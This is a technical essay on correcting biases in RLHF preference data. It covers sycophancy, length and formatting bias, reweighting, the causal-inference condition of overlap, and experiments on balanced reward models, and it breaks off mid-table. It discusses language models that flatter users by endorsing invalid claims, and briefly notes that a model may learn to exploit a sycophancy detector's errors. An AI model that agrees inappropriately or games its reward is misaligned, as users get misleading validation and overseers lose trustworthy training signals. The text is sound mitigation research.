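*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for sycophancy in three sets of human preferences. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from its visitors, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. A language model classified each user claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then rated how far each response endorsed it. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the human majority about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

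| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore appropriate. But Chatbot Arena visitors favoured agreement most strongly when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a poor justification for how they had treated someone. In those cases, Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Applying the same correction for agreement to all three datasets would ignore this difference.

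Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data by whether the claims are valid, and reweighting it where agreement is preferred even though correction is needed. They did not train a reward model on reweighted data, but an example shows how the weights would have to work. Suppose each pair has one response that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, and the user is right in 80% of pairs. Labellers choose the correct response 90% of the time when the user is right and 70% of the time when the user is wrong. They therefore choose the agreeing response in 78% of all pairs.

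| How often the correct response wins | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 90% | 70% |
| Weights for agreement alone | 72% | 89% |
| Weights that condition on correctness | 86% | 86% |

Weights that balance agreement alone replace a bias towards agreeing with one towards contradicting. The weights in the last row put correctness into both parts of the formula:

w = P(label | correctness) / P(label | correctness, agreement)

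The correct response wins 86% of the raw pairs. When the user is wrong, pairs in which labellers chose the correction get a weight of 0.86/0.70 = 1.23, and pairs in which they chose the agreeing response get 0.14/0.30 = 0.47. When the user is right, pairs in which they chose the correct response get 0.96, and pairs in which they chose the wrong one get 1.40. After reweighting, agreement with the user no longer affects which response wins once correctness is known, and the effective sample size is 96% of the data.

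The same formula applies to length, with quality in place of correctness. Unlike label balancing and content balancing, it would remove a preference for length without creating a penalty for it. A network that estimates quality poorly could still use length as a proxy, so it would also need content-balancing weights.

These weights depend on judging correctly who is right, and labellers may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the same people write the prompts and label the responses, because they favour answers that match their own beliefs. The judgement of correctness should therefore come from another source, such as a reference answer or an independent expert.

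How often labellers prefer agreement can also be a misleading guide to whether the reward model favours it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the reward model can fit the labellers' preferences exactly, its average reward for agreement depends on the average log-odds that labellers choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of pair, and labellers choose agreement 60% of the time in nine of them but choose correction 99% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement in 54% of pairs overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so correction earns slightly more reward on average. Reweighting the pairs so that agreement and correction are chosen equally often would favour correction even more.

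They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the finished reward instead of using weights, but only on prompts where the user is wrong. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the language model more sycophantic than it was at the start. They derive the penalty mathematically and have not trained a model with it. The method also needs a detector of agreement that stays reliable when a language model learns to exploit its errors.

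Many claims have no agreed answer to condition on. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) test for sycophancy by removing the user's opinion from the prompt and generating new responses. If the substance of the answer changes, the original agreement was probably deference rather than sincere judgement. They found that their fitted reward encouraged sycophancy, and that penalising sycophancy made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of training. To use this test on existing preference pairs, a developer would need access to the models that wrote the responses, but many datasets do not identify those models.

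When a language model supplies the labels, the bias may come from its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set of criteria rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained a small Llama model once with criteria that emphasised the value and once with criteria that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first case and 36.9% in the second. They chose the values for their likely link to sycophancy, so the gap does not show how common the problem is. A developer who finds criteria that reward inappropriate agreement can rewrite them and relabel the pairs, which removes the cause without estimating any weights.

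## Do preference data overlap enough to be reweighted?

After deciding which part of a cue's effect to remove, a developer still needs data that can show that part. Reweighting cannot create missing pairs, so balancing length against quality requires some pairs in which the better response is shorter.

### What positivity requires of preference pairs

Put the two responses of each pair in random order. Let t be 1 if the first response is longer and 0 if the second is, and let c be the measured content of the pair. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, distinguish a plain and a strict form of positivity:

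plain: 0 < P(t = 1 | c) < 1

strict: η ≤ P(t = 1 | c) ≤ 1 − η, for a fixed η between 0 and 0.5

The condition has to hold for every c that occurs. With unlimited data, plain positivity is enough to identify the effect of length. Strict positivity also limits stabilised weights to 0.5/η, as clipping does. Without such a limit, the errors of methods that assume little about the outcome are no longer guaranteed to shrink at the usual rate as the sample grows.

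Label-balancing weights divide by P(label | cues) instead. They require every combination of cues to be chosen sometimes and rejected sometimes, regardless of content. Ordinary data usually meet this condition for length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that chosen and rejected responses overlap heavily at all lengths. In *PIKA* (2025), a synthetic dataset with five candidate responses per prompt, chosen responses are only 7.5% longer on average than rejected ones. The longest candidate is chosen for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance.

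Neither result shows that length overlaps with content. Short responses could win often on simple questions and almost never on hard ones, so a dataset can suit label balancing but not content balancing.

### Combinations that never occur and combinations that rarely do

Suppose the complete response is the longer one in every pair, and labellers choose it 90% of the time. A reward model could give 2.2 points for completeness and nothing for length, or the reverse. Both versions predict 90% for every pair, so they have the same loss however the pairs are weighted. But if a short complete response is compared with a long incomplete one, the first version gives the complete response a 90% chance of being chosen and the second gives it 10%.

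The usual diagnostics can miss a complete lack of overlap. If the better response were always longer, a propensity model would assign a probability of 1 to every pair. All the weights would then be 0.5, and the effective sample size would equal the full sample. Effective sample size can therefore help detect rare combinations, but not ones that are missing altogether.

The data in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to this situation. Claude Opus 4.6 produced legal work at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks, and practising lawyers made 1,530 pairwise judgements. The longer output was the higher-quality one in 99.3% of comparisons. Content-balancing weights would be about 0.5 for those comparisons and 71 for the remaining 0.7%, so about 11 judgements would carry half the total weight, and the effective sample size would be about 43. Yang and colleagues made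 new pairs that reversed the relationship between length and quality.

Rating errors can also make overlap look better than it is. Suppose the better response is longer in 99.3% of pairs, but a developer's quality ratings rank the wrong response higher in 5% of pairs. The better response will then appear to be shorter in 5.6% of pairs, and 88% of those will be rating errors. The weight on these pairs would be about 9 instead of 71, which looks more manageable, but it would mostly amplify rating errors.

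The rarer a combination is, the harder it is to estimate the effect of length. D'Amour and colleagues give a lower limit on the variance of an effect estimate, in which the noise in the outcome is divided by the propensity e for treated units and by 1 − e for untreated ones. With equal noise in both groups, this limit is proportional to 1/e + 1/(1 − e), which is 4 at a propensity of 50%, 11 at 10% and 101 at 1%. Estimating the effect of length equally well therefore takes about 25 times as many pairs at 1% as at 50%.

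Collecting more pairs from the same source helps only if the missing combination can occur there. Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021), in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, call a gap fundamental if an underlying rule causes it and practical if there are too few samples. For example, if a company's instructions forbid its model from answering medical questions in under 200 words, another million responses from that model will not include a short medical answer.

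### Positivity for features instead of texts

Almost every pair of texts is unique, so positivity cannot hold for the texts themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out what it takes to predict preferences for new texts anyway. They start from three standard assumptions:

- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the verdict that the labeller would give on the pair they were shown.
- **Unconfoundedness:** the pair that a labeller sees is unrelated to their potential verdicts.
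- **Positivity:** every combination of a prompt and two responses has a non-zero chance of appearing.

Together, these make the observed share of labellers who choose a response equal to the share who would choose it if the pairs were assigned at random. To relax the third assumption, they suppose that a limited set of features captures everything about the texts that affects the reward. They then need only *latent positivity*, which requires every combination of features to have a non-zero chance:

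0 < P(zˣ, z, z′) < 1

where zˣ describes the prompt, and z and z′ describe the two responses. A reward model can then judge a new answer that is short and complete from earlier answers that were short and complete, even if no text is repeated.

They used UltraFeedback, which rates each response from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions, to test how much weak overlap matters. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label the pairs. They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the differences in the two scores. The reward models were trained on only the texts and labels. One test set matched the training data, and the other contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

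| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the scores disagree (normal approximation) | 50% | 40% | 30% | 14% |
| Accuracy on matching test data | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy when the scores disagree | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by 6.7 points when the scores disagreed but by only 1.7 points on the matching data, so an ordinary test would barely show the problem. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the problem affects the dataset as people normally use it.

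Every combination still occurred in these training sets, so accuracy fell because some combinations were rare, not because they were missing. When the two scores agree on a pair, the label is the same whatever their relative importance. Only pairs in which they disagree show which score matters more, and at a correlation of 0.9 there are about 2,150 of them. Weighting these pairs more heavily might recover some of the lost accuracy. Giving them half the total weight would reduce the effective sample size to about 7,400, which is acceptable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not try this, and it would require the two scores that they withheld from the models.

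Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's other experiment removes overlap completely. In HH-RLHF, labellers judged responses to requests for help by helpfulness, and responses to prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour by harmlessness. An extended version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of responses to harmful prompts. They trained on 30,000 pairs and varied the share of pairs whose prompt type matched the labelling objective.

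The table compares three models' accuracy on mismatched pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The base model receives the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model builds one representation of the text and has a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model adds a penalty when the objective can be predicted from this representation.

| Share of matched pairs in training | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
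|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0% | 58.4% | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| Two heads | 62.9% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 53.8% |
| Two heads, adversarial | 63.7% | 62.3% | 58.9% | 53.5% |

With no mismatched pairs in training, all three models fell below 55% accuracy. The adversarial model was 3 points better than the base model with 10% mismatched pairs, but 1.4 points worse with none. The better architecture helped only when the data contained some mismatched pairs to learn from. Accuracy on matched pairs rose by about 2 to 3 points as overlap disappeared, so a developer who tested only on data like the training set would have seen an improvement.

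### A text determines its own length

Positivity can also seem to fail because the propensity model's input determines the treatment. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study effects such as how an email's politeness changes how soon the sender gets a reply. Adjusting for the whole text should cover every confounder in it, but the text also determines whether the email is polite, so the propensity given the text is always 0 or 1. The same problem arises with length and formatting, which the response's text also determines. If a writer could have made the same points at a different length, the overlap violation is only apparent.

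Measuring more content makes positivity harder to satisfy even if no single feature reveals the cue. D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict positivity limits how much the averages of the covariates can differ between the treated and untreated groups. For p uncorrelated covariates, measured in standard deviations, and two groups of equal size, the average difference can be at most

√[(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / p]

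With η = 0.1, the limit is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 covariates and 0.03 for 10,000. The groups must therefore be almost identical on most covariates before weighting, even though the weights were meant to make them similar. The limit is looser when covariates are correlated, because each adds less new information about the treatment.

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) demonstrates this in a simulation. A single hidden variable determines the treatment, and the two groups overlap well on it. The analyst sees many noisy indicators of that variable, much as a text contains many words related to its topic. As the number of indicators grows, more of the estimated propensities fall below 0.03 or above 0.97, although the true propensities do not change.

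### Adjusting for less of the text

The remedy is to condition on a summary of the text that keeps the confounders and omits information that only reveals the cue. Gui and Veitch train a language model to predict each text's outcome with and without the treatment. They adjust for these two predictions instead of the text, use them to estimate the propensity, and combine the predictions and the propensity in a doubly robust estimate.

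They tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. The average bias was lower than with the outcome predictions alone in seven of eight settings. In one of those seven, where the true effect was 1, it fell from 0.55 to 0.05. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 57–87% of runs, which is short of 95% but much better than the simpler method's 0–2%.

For preference pairs, the outcome model would estimate a response's chance of winning if it is the longer one and its chance if it is the shorter one, with the content unchanged. These chances are hard to estimate for the same reason that weights are needed. If good responses are nearly always long, the model has few short good ones to learn from and may attribute the effect of quality to length.

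The summary can also still reveal the treatment. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) applied Gui and Veitch's method to about 13,500 products with Amazon reviews, where the treatment was whether the reviews used positive or negative words. Typically, only 2–6% of the estimated propensities were between 0.1 and 0.9. The paper's own method masks the words that define the treatment while training the network, and penalises extreme propensities. It raised the share to 87–98% and had the lowest mean squared error in three of four settings.

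Removing everything that predicts the treatment also removes confounders, which the adjustment needs. In a simulation with word counts, Neubrander and colleagues compared masking with LEACE, a method that erases all linear information about the treatment from a representation. After inverse probability weighting, the bias was 0.009 with masking. With LEACE it was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment. LEACE still produced almost no extreme propensities, so good overlap alone does not show that the adjustment worked.

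Masking works better for some cues than for others. A script can strip headings, bold text and list markers before a model rates the content. Deleting phrases such as "you're absolutely right" removes open flattery, but endorsement of the user's view can run through the whole argument. Length has no particular words to delete, so a developer has to replace the text with a few ratings, such as correctness and completeness, and leave out measures that closely track length, such as the number of sentences.

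*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) offers a way to choose between a rich and a simple summary. It measures *fidelity* by σ², the mean squared error of the outcome model, and *overlap* by ν², the mean squared weight. Lower is better for both. The bias from omitted information is at most σν times two constants that describe how important that information could be. Suppose an embedding gives σ² = 0.15 and ν² = 40, while a short list of ratings gives 0.20 and 5. Then σν is 2.4 for the embedding and 1.0 for the list, so if the constants are the same, the list has the lower limit on bias. The constants may differ, since a short list omits more, and the analyst has to set them by judgement.

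Zhang and Cai use a network to select a small set of words and predict treatment and outcome from them. Their method penalises dependence between the two prediction errors, which suggests that the selection has missed a confounder. On clinical notes with simulated treatments, 11% of propensities fell outside the range 0.03 to 0.97, compared with 29% and 31% for two methods that used the full text. The average bias of the weighted estimate was 0.70, compared with 1.19 and 1.39. But when the confounding information was spread over the whole document, selecting words produced more bias than using all of them. The quality of a response usually depends on the whole text, so this method looks poorly suited to preference pairs.

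### Trimming the pairs that do not overlap

Trimming drops observations whose propensities are too close to 0 or 1. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pairs concern everyday advice, where the better response is longer 60% of the time, and 400 concern mathematical proofs, where it is longer 98% of the time. Balancing content within each type would give a weight of 25 to each of the eight proof pairs whose better response is shorter, and the effective sample size would be about 175. Dropping all the proofs would raise the effective sample size to 576.

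The weighted data would then contain no evidence about proofs, so the reward model would have to judge them by what it had learned from advice. D'Amour and colleagues point out that trimming changes the effect being estimated unless the effect is the same everywhere. A uniform effect is doubtful for length, whose value depends on the task. Overlap weights reduce the influence of the proofs gradually instead of removing them, but they also shift the estimate towards advice.

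Trimming can also leave very little data. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if the best possible classifier predicts the treatment with accuracy A, the share of observations with propensities between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − A)/η. If measured content predicts which response is longer with 98% accuracy, at most 20% of the pairs can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. Zhang and Cai add that trimming discards valid texts without balancing those that remain, so the developer still needs to weight them.

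### Which combinations are likely to be missing

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect few answers to be both complete and succinct, because a complete answer often needs elaboration. They also expect professional questions to get formal answers, which leaves few informal ones for comparison. The table gives similar examples for the other cues.

| Cue | What the data probably contain | What weighting also needs |
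|---|---|---|
| Length | A full explanation that beats a short, partial one | A full explanation in three sentences beside a long one that omits a step |
| Formatting | A better guide with numbered steps | A better guide in plain paragraphs beside a worse one with headings |
| Praise | A warm response that accepts the user's claim | A warm response that corrects the user beside a curt one that agrees |

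Some gaps in the data are easier to fill than others. A developer can write short, correct answers to school mathematics problems, as Fein and colleagues did, but a shortened answer about drug interactions may omit one of the interactions.

Collecting more data cannot create overlap for agreement with the user. If the measured content includes both whether the user is right and which response is correct, it also determines which response agrees with the user, so the propensity is 0 or 1. The developer has to leave out whether the user is right and balance agreement against correctness across prompts. If users are right in 80% of pairs, the pairs where the user is wrong get a weight of 2.5 and the others get 0.625. This assumes that the two groups of prompts are otherwise similar. If users are mostly wrong about medicine and mostly right about cooking, reweighting cannot separate the effect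 of agreement from the effect of topic unless it also balances topic.

The cues must also overlap jointly. Suppose a developer divides pairs into 20 kinds of prompt and records whether the better response is longer, whether it has more formatting and whether it is more agreeable. That makes 8 × 20 = 160 combinations. A dataset of 80,000 pairs has an average of 500 per combination, but the better response will rarely be shorter, plainer and less agreeable at once. That combination can be empty for half the kinds of prompt even if each cue has plenty of overlap on its own.

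### Auditing a dataset before weighting it

These checks need quality ratings for at least a sample of the pairs, but no reward-model training.

1. **Choose the weights first.** For label balancing, check that each combination of cues both wins and loses. For content balancing, check that each kind of content appears with the better response longer and with it shorter.
2. **Count pairs before fitting anything.** Tabulate the combinations separately for each kind of prompt. An empty cell shows up here even though it may not show up in the weights.
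3. **Read the rare pairs.** Have someone who doesn't see the original ratings check a sample of pairs in which the better response is shorter or plainer. If most of them are rating errors, the true overlap is worse than the table suggests.
4. **Test how predictable the cue is.** Train a classifier to predict which response is longer from the measured content, and test it on held-out pairs. At 95% accuracy, at most half of the pairs can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, and at 99%, at most a tenth.
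5. **Look for features that reveal the cue.** If accuracy is high, remove suspect features one at a time, starting with embeddings and anything that counts words or sentences. If the propensities become moderate when a near-copy of length is gone, the gap was only apparent. If they become moderate only when the quality rating is gone, the gap is real, and removing the rating would discard the confounder.
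6. **Describe where overlap fails.** Wolf and colleagues sort the estimated propensities into 100 bins, look for bins that contain only one treatment group, and test whether chance could explain them, correcting for the number of tests. They then fit a small decision tree that describes the affected region in plain rules. In a company's email data, it recovered a group of customers that they had removed on purpose. For preference pairs, a rule might read "coding prompts with a quality gap above 2 points". The test looks for fundamental gaps, so passing it doesn't rule out very large weights.
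7. **Compute the effective sample size for each kind of prompt.** An overall figure of 80% can hide a figure of 5% for proofs. Also check how much of the total weight the ten heaviest pairs carry.
8. **Decide what to do about each gap.** Weighting is reasonable where contrary pairs are common. Where they are rare, the choice is between trimming, overlap weights and collecting more data, and where they are absent, someone has to write new pairs. Record which kinds of prompt were trimmed, so that later users know where the reward model is extrapolating.

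## Does a network trained on balanced or weighted pairs lose the bias?

Even if the data overlap well and the weights balance length exactly, a network large enough to rank every training pair correctly may learn the same thing whatever the weights are.

### Why weights can fade during training

Let m be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, in points. Once m is more than a few points, the log loss is almost exactly e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

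w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as taking 2.3 points off the lead. This matters a lot when leads are 2 or 3 points and hardly at all when they are 100. If the network ranks every training pair correctly, the leads keep growing, because doubling all the scores lowers the loss on every pair.

For a reward that is a linear function of some features, theorists have proved where this process ends. Let dᵢ be the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses in pair i. Gradient descent approaches the direction θ that solves

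maximise minᵢ θ · dᵢ subject to ‖θ‖ = 1

This is the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest lead as large as possible and does not depend on the weights. Good overlap does not prevent this, because although it stops the cues from predicting every label, a network that reads the full text can still recognise each pair by its particular words.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary deep networks behave like the linear ones. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), no clear relationship remained. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, while models that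 differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to recognise paraphrases, but the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. With 5% of the cat and dog labels flipped, the network could still fit every training image, and the weights still made little difference.

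An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence, presumably because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not have this effect. Byrd and Lipton find the L2 result awkward because the weights' influence then depends on a penalty that is unrelated to the developer's target distribution.

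### Why larger networks can rely more on the cue

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that bias can persist in weighted networks and even grow with their size. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlated with gender. They weighted the four combinations of hair colour and gender equally and measured the error on whichever combination the network handled worst. This error was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for the largest ones, which fitted the training data perfectly and had a lower average error.

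One explanation is that large networks tend towards the solution that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. Suppose the longer response won 950 of 1,000 pairs, and the best available signal of quality picks the winner 70% of the time. A network that relies on length has to memorise 50 exceptions, while one that relies on quality has to memorise 300. Weighting the pairs does not change these counts, but discarding pairs does. If a developer keeps only 50 of the 950 pairs that the longer response won, length has 50 exceptions among the remaining 100 pairs and quality has about 30, so relying on quality takes less memorising.

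Subsampling worked much better than weighting for large networks. On the hair task, a large network trained on a balanced subset of 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted network.

Preference data are far less lopsided than the data in the simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, where 90% of the examples followed the cue. Their theorem about large models assumes at least 99.95%. When the split was even, larger models did better on the worst group. If the longer response wins only 60% of pairs, a network that relies on length has to memorise 400 exceptions in 1,000, compared with 300 if it relies on a quality signal that picks the winner 70% of the time. But a network can detect length almost perfectly, while quality is hard to judge. If the quality signal picked the winner only 58% of the time, it would leave 420 exceptions, and relying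 on length would again need less memorising.

### When weights keep their effect

Weights keep their effect if training stops early or if the network cannot fit all the labels. A common example of the second case is last-layer retraining, in which a developer retrains only the final linear layer of a large network. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) show in *Thumb on the Scale* that weights work there but have to be larger than the usual ones.

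They study two classes of unequal size. Their result carries over to length if we write every pair as the longer response minus the shorter one. The classes are then "the longer response won" and "the longer response lost", and the model's constant term is a fixed bonus for being longer. Let π be the share of pairs that the longer response lost, and let δ be the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of pairs. The bonus is zero when the pairs it lost have ρ times the weight of the pairs it won, where

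ρ = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio from inverse probability weighting, and the second corrects for limited data. The table gives ρ for a last layer with 4,096 inputs.

| Longer response wins | Usual ratio | ρ with 80,000 pairs | ρ with 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| 95% | 19 | 38 | No ratio works |

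The usual weights are nearly right when the imbalance is mild but can be far too small when it is severe. The formula assumes a squared loss and normally distributed features, so its exact values will not transfer to a reward model. In image experiments, Stromberg and colleagues also found that the weight needed to be larger when there was less retraining data.

In this setting, weighting works better than subsampling, the opposite of what Sagawa and colleagues found. Discarding pairs leaves fewer examples for the same number of parameters, which raises δ by a factor of 1/(2π), or tenfold in the 95% case. The better choice therefore depends on whether the network can fit every training pair.

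For networks that can fit every training pair, changing the loss works better than weighting it. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analyse a loss that multiplies the score by a factor Δ. For preference pairs this would be −log σ(Δᵢmᵢ), where mᵢ is the preferred response's lead in score. A weight changes the lead by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as scores grow, but a multiplier changes it in proportion, so its effect persists. If Δ is 0.6 for pairs the longer response won and 0.4 for the rest, the network eventually gives the second group leads 1.5 times as large. They prove that a suitable choice of Δ keeps the worst-group error low in a linear model even under extreme imbalance, while weighted log loss can fail badly.

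Lai and Muthukumar (2024) prove in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error* that a stronger correction of this kind lowers the worst-group error but reduces average accuracy. In their analysis, an L2 penalty changes only the constants in the error bounds, so it would not remove the trade-off.

### How long reward models train

Developers usually stop training reward models long before the effect of weighting the pairs would fade. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* describes reward models trained for one epoch on 30,000 pairs. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. They cite earlier findings that a single epoch is best for avoiding overfitting.

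During the first epoch, every pair is new to the network, so the weighted gradients point, on average, in the direction that lowers the loss on the balanced distribution, regardless of the network's size. Memorising a pair can lower the training loss only when the network trains on that pair again.

Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models for five epochs to see what they learned about each pair. Even then, the chosen response's average lead was close to zero for most pairs, far from the large leads at which weights stop mattering. Wang and colleagues provide direct evidence from a newer model with 9 billion parameters. Their patterning weights and their cruder length-only rule each changed the reward model's accuracy on Hard pairs by more than ten points.

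Fading weights are therefore a minor concern in ordinary reward-model training. They could matter more when the preference data are cleaner, and so easier to fit, or when balancing makes the data slower to learn from. Singhal and colleagues report slower convergence for some of their changes to the data. A developer can check for the problem by tracking training accuracy on the pairs that the shorter response won. If it approaches 100% while accuracy on similar held-out pairs stays low, the network is memorising the training pairs.

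### The first direct test of length balancing

Singhal and colleagues studied how much of RLHF's apparent success comes from length, using Llama 7B models and three datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to open questions, and Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD has dialogues without human labels. A language model wrote the preferred and rejected responses under contrasting prompts, some of which asked for unhelpful output.

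"A Long Way to Go" first compared responses of similar length from before and after reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, these showed only 2% of the overall gain in reward, so nearly all of the gain came from longer responses. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The paper then replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. In simulated human comparisons on WebGPT, the language model trained with the formula beat the starting model 56% of the time, and the one trained with the real reward model did so 58% of the time. On RLCD, the rates were 64% with the formula and 63% with the reward model.

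To remove the bias, they sorted the pairs by length difference into bins of 10 tokens. If the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, for example, they randomly discarded pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size. This label balancing by subsampling evens out the whole distribution of length differences, not only the average. In a separate experiment, they kept all the original pairs and added 25% more, in which a prompt's own rejected response was labeled as better than a response borrowed from another prompt.

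The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy, ordinary data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy, with borrowed responses | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
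| Correlation, ordinary data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Correlation, with borrowed responses | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but barely changed it on RLCD, and it reduced accuracy on all three.

Some loss of accuracy is inevitable because the test pairs also favour longer responses. A model that always picked the longer response would score 55.7% on WebGPT. A model that stops relying on length therefore scores lower, even if it gets no worse at judging content. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* makes the same point about its own test set, where the longer response won 58% of the time.

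On WebGPT, though, the balanced model's accuracy was only 52.6%. With 1,600 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so that is about two standard errors above chance. The model lost its length bias but seems to have learned little in its place, which fits the finding that almost all of WebGPT's reward gain came from length. Stack offers more to learn from, and the balanced model still reached 61.9% there. Reinforcement learning with that model shortened responses from an average of 203 tokens to 148. They still won 57% of comparisons against responses from a policy trained with the ordinary reward model, which averaged 257 tokens.

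The RLCD result is the hardest to explain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs dominates training. In the five-epoch runs on all three datasets, the pairs where the model scored the preferred response furthest above the other were mostly ones where the preferred response was longer. When a model confidently preferred the wrong response, that response was usually the longer one.

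The correlation may also arise because longer responses contain more helpful content. RLCD's preferred responses come from prompts that ask for helpful answers, so the reward model can learn to recognise helpful content, and its 73.1% accuracy shows that it learned something besides length. The responses average only 45 tokens, so one more helpful sentence makes a response noticeably longer, and a model that rewarded the sentence but ignored length would still produce a high correlation. Rewriting the same response at two lengths could distinguish these explanations, but Singhal and colleagues did not try it. Reinforcement learning with the balanced RLCD model still lengthened responses, from 59 tokens to 82, and the resulting responses lost 56% of comparisons against those produced by training with the ordinary reward model.

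Borrowed responses left more of the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but removed more of it on RLCD, and they did not reduce accuracy on any dataset.

### A second test on WebGPT

Bu and colleagues repeated the balancing on WebGPT with a different base model, Vicuna 7B. They compared balancing with ODIN, which has separate outputs for quality and length, and with their own adaptive method, which learns from the prompt how much length should count. They also grouped the test pairs by how the two responses compared in length. Judging by the error rates, the longer response was preferred in the pairs they call length-sensitive and rejected in those they call length-neutral.

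| | Ordinary | Balanced | ODIN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Correlation of reward and length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Errors, length-sensitive pairs | 19% | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Errors, length-neutral pairs | 64% | 37% | 39% | 47% |
| Average length after RL | 261 | 125 | 206 | 228 |
| Wins / losses against ordinary | – | 25% / 45% | 28% / 31% | 37% / 28% |

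This balanced model reached 59.1% accuracy, so the near-chance accuracy in the earlier test was not due to balanced WebGPT data alone. The base model and training details must also matter.

Balancing also overcorrected for length. The ordinary reward model made far more errors when the shorter response was better, while the balanced one made somewhat more when the longer response was better. The language model trained against the balanced reward model wrote responses averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before training. One would expect label balancing to penalise length in this way when longer responses win partly because they are better. GPT-4o, the judge, may itself favour longer responses, which would exaggerate the losses. But the model trained with the adaptive method also wrote shorter responses than the one trained with the ordinary method, and it won more often than it lost, which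 suggests that the right correction depends on the prompt.

### Would weighting have done better than subsampling?

Subsampling and label-balancing weights are designed to produce the same training distribution, so they should remove about the same amount of bias when training lasts one epoch, but they retain different amounts of data. If the longer response wins a share p of the pairs, subsampling keeps at most 2(1 − p) of them, while weighting gives an effective sample size of about 4p(1 − p) times the number of pairs.

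| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
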